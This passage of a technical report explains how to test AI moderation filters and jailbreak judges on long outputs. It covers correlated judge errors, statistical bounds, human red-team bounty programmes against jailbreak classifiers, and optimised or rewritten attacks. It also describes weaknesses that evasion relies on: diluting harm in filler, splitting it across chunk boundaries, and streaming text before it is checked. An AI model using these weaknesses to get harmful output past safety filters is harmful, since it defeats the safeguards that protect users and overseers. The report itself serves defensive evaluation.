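Suppose an exercise produces 200 harmful outputs, half with the harmful passage at the start and half with it in the middle. The filter and the judge both have a recall of 0.9 at the start and 0.5 in the middle. The table compares the truth with the results from two judges, one whose errors are independent of the filter's and one that is the same model as the filter.

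| | Truth | Judge with independent errors | Same model as the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 200 | 140 | 140 |
| Harmful outputs that the filter let through | 60 | 34 | 0 |
| Unsafe recall | 70% | 76% | 100% |

If the same model filled both roles, measured recall would be perfect in the middle of the text, even though the filter misses half of the harmful passages there. The operator would then overstate the filter's coverage, meaning the range of lengths, positions and kinds of harm over which it reaches a stated recall.

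Different models do not necessarily make independent errors. Schwinn and colleagues compared four judges with human labels on a balanced set. Three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of all outputs, but on only 17% to 30% of those that every other judge got wrong. If errors were independent, each judge's accuracy would have been the same in both cases. A panel that votes would therefore repeat many of its members' mistakes.

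Their study, however, mainly shows errors in the other direction. People labelled only outputs that an automatic judge had already called harmful, so the study can reveal the judge's false alarms but not its misses. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of the 6,642 outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless, though the percentages printed beside these counts are reversed. These false alarms make attacks look more successful than they are. To find harm that both the filter and the judge missed, people have to read outputs that the judge called safe.

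A judge may also never receive the harmful part. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 responses. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones, while three general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65%. The general-purpose models received only the first 512 tokens of each response. In the pesticide answer, the dangerous instructions begin at token 701, so even an accurate judge with this limit would have called the answer safe.

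### Labels that don't depend on the judge

A placement test needs no judge, because the tester already knows whether the inserted passage is harmful. This is the most reliable remedy, but it works only for texts the tester assembles. When a model writes the output in response to an attack, a judge still has to decide whether the output is harmful.

People can make that decision, but they also make mistakes. Gao had two annotators independently check 80 responses for which added text had changed a judge's verdict. They agreed on 75, and all 80 turned out to be harmful. In two of the five disagreements, the harmless framing had misled one annotator as it had the judges. Long texts are even harder to review. At 250 words per minute, one output of 32,768 words takes more than two hours to read, and a tired reader may well skip the middle.

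If the tester knows where the suspicious passage is, they can give a judge only that passage and the user's question. This removes the filler, but the judge can still be wrong. The six guards that Chen and colleagues examined still missed about 30% of harmful texts when given only the needle and the template. As with chunked detection, the judge also loses the context. If nobody knows where the harm is, a judge could check overlapping pieces of the output and pass every flagged piece to a person. The many false alarms would take up reviewers' time but wouldn't distort the result.

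Where a judge has to score the whole output, the tester can correct for its errors. Gao recommends measuring the judge's precision and recall on a sample with human labels and multiplying the reported success rate of attacks by the precision. That removes false alarms but leaves out the harm that the judge missed. The full correction also divides by recall:

true success rate ≈ reported success rate × precision / recall

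If a judge with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 marks 3% of attacks as successful, the true rate is about 9%. The sample used to measure precision and recall must have the same response lengths and harmful passage positions as the red-team exercise, because a judge with a recall of 0.97 on short responses may have a recall of 0.3 on long ones.

### Fixed grids

Testing a filter on a fixed grid of lengths and positions, such as SafetyNIAH's, gives a recall with a margin of error for each cell. Testers can repeat the test after every update and use it to compare filters. The test doesn't measure how well a filter detects attacks outside the grid, and an operator may tune a filter to pass it.

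Chen and colleagues also used a fixed set of 960 long prompts, in which 80 harmful requests appear at the front, middle or end of harmless text. Six guards caught 65% of the prompts on average, from 35% for NemotronGuard V2 to 93% for Qwen3Guard. Routed chunking raised the average to 81%. But the prompts were written before the defence existed, and the team didn't search for new ones that the chunked guards would miss. An opponent who knows that the operator splits the text might get more than the remaining 19% past the guards.

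### Automated search

An automated search generates attacks, checks the results and uses them to choose the next attack. Gao ran several tests of increasing strength on the HarmBench classifier, always leaving the harmful text intact. Adding text from a short fixed list changed 3.4% of the classifier's correct "harmful" verdicts. A search through a fixed library changed one of 15. A search that used the classifier's own weights to optimise the added text changed 21 of 30, or 70%. The first result alone would have made the classifier look robust.

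A successful search proves that a weakness exists and gives a rough idea of the effort needed to find it, while an unsuccessful one proves only that the method failed within its search budget. Gao's search failed to break nine of 30 cases, but it was short, and Gao expects a longer one to break more. An opponent needs the filter's weights to run this kind of search, so the result applies mainly to open models.

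Kramár and colleagues tested their probes, which detect cyberattack requests, on a set they call adaptive red teaming. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack to be less direct, and an automatic rater checked that the request still led to a harmful response.

| Filter | Plain short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
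| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 13.42% | 33.87% |

The selected probe's miss rate was 14 times as high on the rewritten attacks as on the long-context ones. Good results on placement evidently don't carry over to changes in wording. All of these attacks were prompts, not outputs.

The test was hardly adaptive, despite its name. The team first built a search that gave the attacking model feedback after each attempt, but it did not perform significantly better than a single rewrite, so they used the single rewrite. The 42.46% is therefore the miss rate against an opponent who makes one attempt and gets no feedback.

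A search can also appear to succeed because the judge made a mistake. Some attacks in the study by Schwinn and colleagues try up to 10,000 times per request and count as successful if the judge flags any output as harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless outputs, it will produce about ten false successes in 10,000 tries. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

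### Human red teaming

People can invent attacks that no test grid contains and no program would generate. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of Anthropic's classifiers through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. About 183 actively participated. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all dangerous questions in a field. Participants had ten questions about weapons and could earn up to $15,000 per report.

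Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. No participant got more than six answers at full detail across all their reports. The system achieved this by being very strict. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is far too much for a real product.

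The programme also exposed two problems outside the classifiers. First, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Testing a grid of placements on the classifier alone would not have revealed this error. Second, a model graded each answer against a list of expected facts, and long answers could gain points through length alone. The team believes that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested, so the grading made the protection look weaker than it was.

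*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports similar programmes for four later systems, with eight questions each. An attack is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 |
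| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The production system had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks, with one found in 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. A rate based on one success is very uncertain. If this system were no better than the one with separate classifiers, the same number of attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 12%.

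These programmes test a whole system, so they don't measure recall for the output filter alone or by position. They did find that one class of successful attacks on the older system spread harmful information over several parts of a larger text, a kind of placement that single-needle grids leave out. The exchange classifier was partly a response to those attacks.

### What zero misses can establish

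Suppose a filter catches everything in n independent tries. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a filter catches all 70 needles at one position, the upper bound on its miss rate there is about 4.3%. A filter with that miss rate would still let through at least one of 50 independent tries with a probability of about 89%. For the bounds to hold at all five positions at once, each must be about 4.6/n, where n is the number of needles at that position, or 6.6% with 70 needles.

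In human red teaming, it isn't clear what to count as n. One person may send hundreds of versions of the same idea, and these are far from independent. Many attempts also don't test the filter at all. When Sharma and colleagues gave a sample of their participants' prompts to a model with no safety training and no classifiers, only about 16% produced answers that met the half-detail threshold. Counting the 183 active participants instead of their attempts gives an upper bound of 1.6%, so as many as 160 of 10,000 similar people, given similar time and rewards, might find a universal jailbreak. One of them could then publish the method for everyone else.

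The bound also assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test, but an opponent who learns will choose attacks that don't. Suppose a filter misses one in 100,000 ordinary attempts, and the same unusual arrangement of text causes every miss. A test with 10,000 random attempts would probably find no misses and give a bound of 0.03%, which is correct for random attempts. But an opponent who finds the arrangement can use it every time, and the filter will then miss close to 100% of that opponent's attacks.

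The two-stage cascade had a similar outcome. In 569,000 attempts, no participant found a single attack that got answers to all the questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The 3/n rule would put the success rate of such attacks below about one in 190,000. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, experts outside the programme still found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

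## Testing placement across deployed moderation systems

An operator can use a filter hosted by a company such as OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon instead of running its own guard model. The operator then can't inspect the filter's weights or token scores, and may have little control over its threshold. The operator can still test placement, because the test needs only texts and the filter's verdicts, but the results depend on how the service handles long text.

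### What each service accepts and returns

| Service | Most text per call | Longer text | Streamed output | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Undocumented | Undocumented | Scored only when complete | A flag, 13 labels and 13 scores; no location |
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | 10,000 characters | The caller splits it | No streaming mode documented | Severity in four categories |
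| Filter built into Azure OpenAI (Microsoft) | Buffer size undocumented | Checked buffer by buffer | Held back until checked, or released at once | Severity in four categories; approximate location if released at once |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 25,000 characters, according to one developer | An error, according to the same developer | Held back until checked, or released at once | Confidence levels; number of characters checked |

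Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives Azure's limit as 10,000 characters per call and tells callers to split longer texts. Microsoft's *Text Operations* specifies that these are Unicode characters. SafetyNIAH's filler averages about six characters per word, so each call can hold about 1,700 words, and a 32,768-word text takes 20 calls.

Amazon's limit is less certain. In *feat(guardrails): chunk large Bedrock guardrail requests to avoid 429*, the developer giulio-leone reported that longer requests fail with error 429. AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* lists that code for too much traffic from the customer and a different code for invalid input. If the developer is right, a program that waits and resends the same text after this error will never get a verdict.

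OpenAI's *Create moderation* lists the fields of a request but gives no maximum length. In the forum thread *Moderation raises 429 rate limit error for long input* (2024), users of an older OpenAI model tried to find one. One user got a response to an input of 2.5 million tokens, but another got an error for 6,000 characters of text containing Chinese, which the service counted as 20,493 tokens. A participant recalled that earlier documentation described the endpoint splitting long texts and reporting the highest score. If the endpoint still does this with the current model, it is already a chunked filter.

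A tester can check from outside whether a filter splits long text into pieces. If it does, the score should fall as the tester adds filler around a harmful passage, then level off once the text fills one piece. If the pieces don't overlap, moving the passage a few words at a time should also produce dips at regular intervals, where a boundary between pieces cuts the passage. A filter that reads the whole text at once would not show these regular dips.

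To add Google's Model Armor or NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails to the comparison, a tester would need the same facts about each.

### Code between the application and the filter

If a service limits the text per call, the customer's code must split long answers, and mistakes in that code can look like weaknesses in the filter. In the OpenAI thread, one program worked around the failed requests by halving the text, checking each half and keeping the highest score in each category. Another cut off the last tenth of the text and tried again. The second program removes the end of the answer before the filter receives it, so a tester would find poor recall on harmful passages near the end even if the filter were perfect.

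Ready-made software involves similar choices. A client library from RageAgainstThePixel splits texts into pieces, lets the caller set their size and overlap, and stops at the first flag. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway, a program between the application and the model, that can send Amazon's filter 50 streamed tokens at a time. The 150 dangerous tokens in the pesticide answer would then arrive in three or four batches. By default, the gateway checks only the input, so a tester who left that setting unchanged would measure zero recall on outputs because the filter never received them.

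Pricing also affects the size of the pieces. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs* (2024) recommends batches of about 1,000 characters, because Amazon charges for a full 1,000-character unit even if a batch has only 600. A 100-word harmful passage makes up about 60% of such a batch, so dilution is hardly a problem. But if the batches don't overlap, a boundary will split about 60% of passages that long.

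Amazon's service makes one of these mistakes easier to find. In its response, *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* gives the number of characters the filter checked and the total number of characters. If the first number is lower, the filter skipped part of the text.

Because of these differences, a comparison needs two runs. One should split text as each vendor recommends, to measure what a customer would get. The other should send identical pieces to every service, so that differences in recall come from the classifiers rather than the size of the pieces.

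### What the user sees during streaming

OpenAI can return moderation scores along with a generated answer, but when the answer is streamed, the scores arrive only after the model has finished. An application that displays text as the model writes it therefore can't use these scores to stop a harmful answer partway through.

Microsoft and Amazon hold text back by default until their filters have checked it, but customers can choose to release it immediately. In that mode, Microsoft's *Content filtering* promises a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation. The dangerous part of the pesticide answer is only about 700 characters long, so a user could read all of it before the stream stops. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* likewise warns that users may see inappropriate content before the scan finishes, and gives no maximum delay.

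When Microsoft's filter releases text immediately, it also returns the start and end positions of the stretch each verdict covers. In Microsoft's example of a blocked answer, that stretch is 991 characters long. The filter counts positions from the start of the prompt, so a tester can subtract the prompt's length and check whether the flagged stretch contains the harmful passage.

A filter built into a model service checks what the model writes, so a tester can't simply give it a prepared text with a harmful passage 75% of the way through. The tester could instead cut prepared texts into batches like those the built-in filter checks and send them to the same vendor's standalone moderation service. This is a good approximation only if the filter and the standalone service use the same classifier and threshold.

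### Categories and thresholds

OpenAI's endpoint has a category for advice on illegal acts, but Azure's text service covers sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm, none of which clearly fits instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Azure might therefore pass the pesticide answer wherever the dangerous part appears. If a test contained many such passages, Azure's recall would look low and unusually stable across positions. Customers can add their own categories, but Microsoft limits the standard custom categories to 1,000 characters per call, so the output would also have to be split into smaller pieces.

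OpenAI's numerical scores let a tester choose almost any threshold. Microsoft's *content filter annotations* lists four severity levels for the filter built into Azure OpenAI (safe, low, medium and high), which allow only three useful thresholds. On Amazon's service, customers set the strength of each filter. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives an example in which a filter at high strength blocks content even when its confidence is low. Amazon's detect mode reports results without blocking anything, so customers can test several strengths before choosing one.

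Thresholds can also become outdated. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint and warns that policies based on scores may need recalibration. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* lists a date-stamped version of the model, which testers can use to keep the filter unchanged during a test.

### A protocol for comparing services

The following steps work for any service that accepts text and returns a verdict:

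1. Choose categories of harm that all the services cover, and collect harmful passages in those categories.
2. Send each passage to every service without filler. Record each service's recall, and mark the passages that all of them flag as common needles.
3. Match each harmful passage with a harmless one of the same length and on the same subject. For the pesticide instructions, this could be advice on storing the product safely.
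4. Put both kinds of passage into the same filler at the same lengths and positions. Include lengths just below and just above every documented limit.
5. Use half of the harmless texts to choose thresholds that give every service the same false-positive rate at each length. Check the rates on the other half.
6. Report recall separately for every length and position, along with the false-positive rate and the share of calls that failed.

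If a service misses a passage even without filler, testers can learn little about placement from its missing the same passage in a long text. The comparison therefore uses common needles, the passages that every service catches when they are shown alone. These are easier to catch than average, so recall on them overstates how much harm a service catches. Testers must also report recall on all the passages shown alone.

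If a service returns only a few levels, the tester can measure its false-positive rate at one level and set the other services to match that rate. The harmless texts should include refusals, because OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. The tester should count failed calls according to what the application does next. For example, OpenAI's service can return an error instead of scores, and if the application still displays a harmful answer, that counts as a miss.

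Traffic limits can make a large test slow. The 11,200 response texts in SafetyNIAH contain about 120 million tokens. At OpenAI's highest published limit of 500,000 tokens per minute, checking them once would take about four hours. The lowest limit, 10,000 tokens per minute, covers less than a quarter of a single 32,768-word text. Amazon separately limits calls and text units per second, and announced increases to both limits in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (AWS, 2025).

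### Two invented services

Suppose a tester compares two services, Alder and Birch, on 200 harmful passages. Birch returns only "low", "medium" or "high". With "medium" as its threshold, it flags 1% of harmless short texts and 2% of harmless 8,000-word texts. Alder returns exact scores, so the tester sets a separate Alder threshold for each length to match those rates.

Without filler, Alder flags 180 of the 200 harmful passages (90%) and Birch flags 160 (80%). The 150 passages that both services flag become the common needles. The last two columns show estimated recall on all 200 passages, calculated by multiplying each service's recall without filler by the share of common needles it flags.

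| Length and position | Alder, common needles flagged | Birch, common needles flagged | Alder, estimated recall | Birch, estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 words, start | 147 | 141 | 88% | 75% |
| 500 words, middle | 144 | 141 | 86% | 75% |
| 500 words, end | 144 | 138 | 86% | 74% |
| 8,000 words, start | 105 | 120 | 63% | 64% |
| 8,000 words, middle | 60 | 108 | 36% | 58% |
| 8,000 words, end | 54 | 105 | 32% | 56% |

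Alder leads by 11 to 13 points at 500 words. At 8,000 words, the two services are about equal when the harmful passage is at the start, but Alder trails by more than 20 points when it is in the middle or at the end. The estimates assume that passages flagged by only one service are as easy to find in filler as those flagged by both. They are probably harder to find, so testers should place all 200 if they can.

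The tester sends the same needles to both services, so the paired formula for the margin of error applies. Suppose that of 150 common needles placed in the middle of 8,000-word texts, both services flag 50, only Alder flags 10, only Birch flags 58, and neither flags 32. Birch's detection rate is then 32 percentage points higher than Alder's, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

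Which service catches more harmful passages depends on the operator's traffic. If harmful passages are equally common at the three positions, Alder catches about 87% of them in short outputs and 44% in long ones, while Birch catches 75% and 59%. If every output has one of these two lengths, Alder catches more only when at least 56% of the harmful outputs are short. An operator whose users try to evade the filter would compare the weakest positions, where Birch catches 56% and Alder 32%.

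A third option is to run Alder on 500-word pieces. An 8,000-word text would then need 16 verdicts. To keep the false-positive rate for the whole text at 2%, Alder could wrongly flag only about 0.13% of pieces if its errors were independent, compared with the 1% it was allowed on short texts. Its recall at that stricter threshold might be well below 86%. The tester would have to measure Alder with splitting as a separate system.

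### What product comparisons leave out

*Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports OpenAI's own test results for each of the 13 categories as the area under the precision–recall curve, where a perfect filter scores 1. The scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Because the scores differ this much, two placement tests with different mixes of harm could easily produce different average recalls for the same service.

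OpenAI gives no results by length or position, so its scores don't show how well the filter handles long text. The company tested its own product on data available when it released the model in September 2024. OpenAI says it compared the model with Perspective API, another moderation service, but its results table contains only OpenAI's scores, so a customer can't use them to choose between vendors.

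SafetyNIAH varies the length of the text and the position of the harmful passage, but the 15 guards it tests include none of the four services in the table above. It shows that rankings can reverse as texts get longer, since WildGuard did better than Llama Guard 3 at 256 words but worse at 4,096.

An operator choosing a filter for long outputs should therefore check the length of the test texts in rankings such as GuardBench, BELLS or Artificial Analysis's 2026 comparison, and whether recall by position is available. A ranking based on 500-word texts would put Alder first and would not show its problem at 8,000 words.

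The operator should also find out who funded a ranking, who chose the texts, and who set the thresholds. A sponsor that sells one of the filters benefits from conditions that suit it, such as short texts or a particular mix of harms. The published figures may all be correct, but the ranking can't show which filter would perform best under conditions the sponsor left out.

### Posts, comment threads and documents

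Moderation services also check text written by people. Microsoft lists online marketplaces, game chat rooms, social messaging and schools among the uses of Azure's service. The public test sets that OpenAI names consist of tweets, forum posts and comments. Most of the protocol also applies to such text, but the needles should be passages that people wrote, without the stock openings of model answers.

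A post has no prompt, so a tester using a guard model that expects a conversation must submit the post as either a user's message or a model's response. This choice may affect the result. On SafetyNIAH, guards were better at detecting harm at the end of prompts than at the end of responses, so a tester should run the same posts in both roles.

In a comment thread, earlier comments provide some of the context that a prompt would. "Let's all go round tonight" is harmless below an invitation to a party but threatening below a post that gives a stranger's home address. A tester can submit such a comment alone, with the message it answers, and with the whole thread. If the filter catches the comment only when it is submitted with the message it answers, the operator knows to send that much context.

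Threads also divide naturally into comments. In a thread of 200 comments with 50 words each, one abusive comment makes up 0.5% of the text. Checking each comment separately removes that dilution, but a filter that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless comments would raise at least one false alarm in about 63% of harmless threads of this length if its errors were independent. A false alarm may block an entire AI answer but hide just one comment in a thread, so an operator can accept a higher false-positive rate per thread than per AI answer.

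Long documents are more like long AI outputs, and the limits on text per call apply to them too. Sightengine's *What is the maximum text length?* gives the same limit as Azure, 10,000 characters. But character counts can be misleading across languages. In the OpenAI thread, Korean texts made up 0.51% of one user's data but 66.44% of the failed requests. A test on only English documents could miss a failure like this, so the tester should repeat the grid in each major language on the platform.

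The text is finished when it reaches the filter, so there is no streaming delay to measure, and the operator can take longer to check a document before publishing it. But people edit posts and add comments, so the operator also has to decide when to check again. A tester can test this by adding a needle to a document that has already passed and checking whether the system finds it.

A human reviewer may make the final decision on flagged documents. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 documents of 8,000 words, ten of them harmful, and its filter has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The filter will flag about 28 documents, which take about 15 hours to read in full at 250 words per minute. If the operator splits the documents into pieces of 1,700 words and sends reviewers only one flagged piece from each flagged document, the reading takes just over three hours. Splitting also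 helps reviewers find the harmful passage, because OpenAI's endpoint doesn't indicate where it is in the text.

Reviewers also miss some harm. If the filter flags 80% of harmful documents and reviewers recognise 90% of those, the whole system catches 72%. To measure how often reviewers miss harmful passages at each position, a tester can add documents with known harmful passages to the review queue without telling reviewers which documents are tests.
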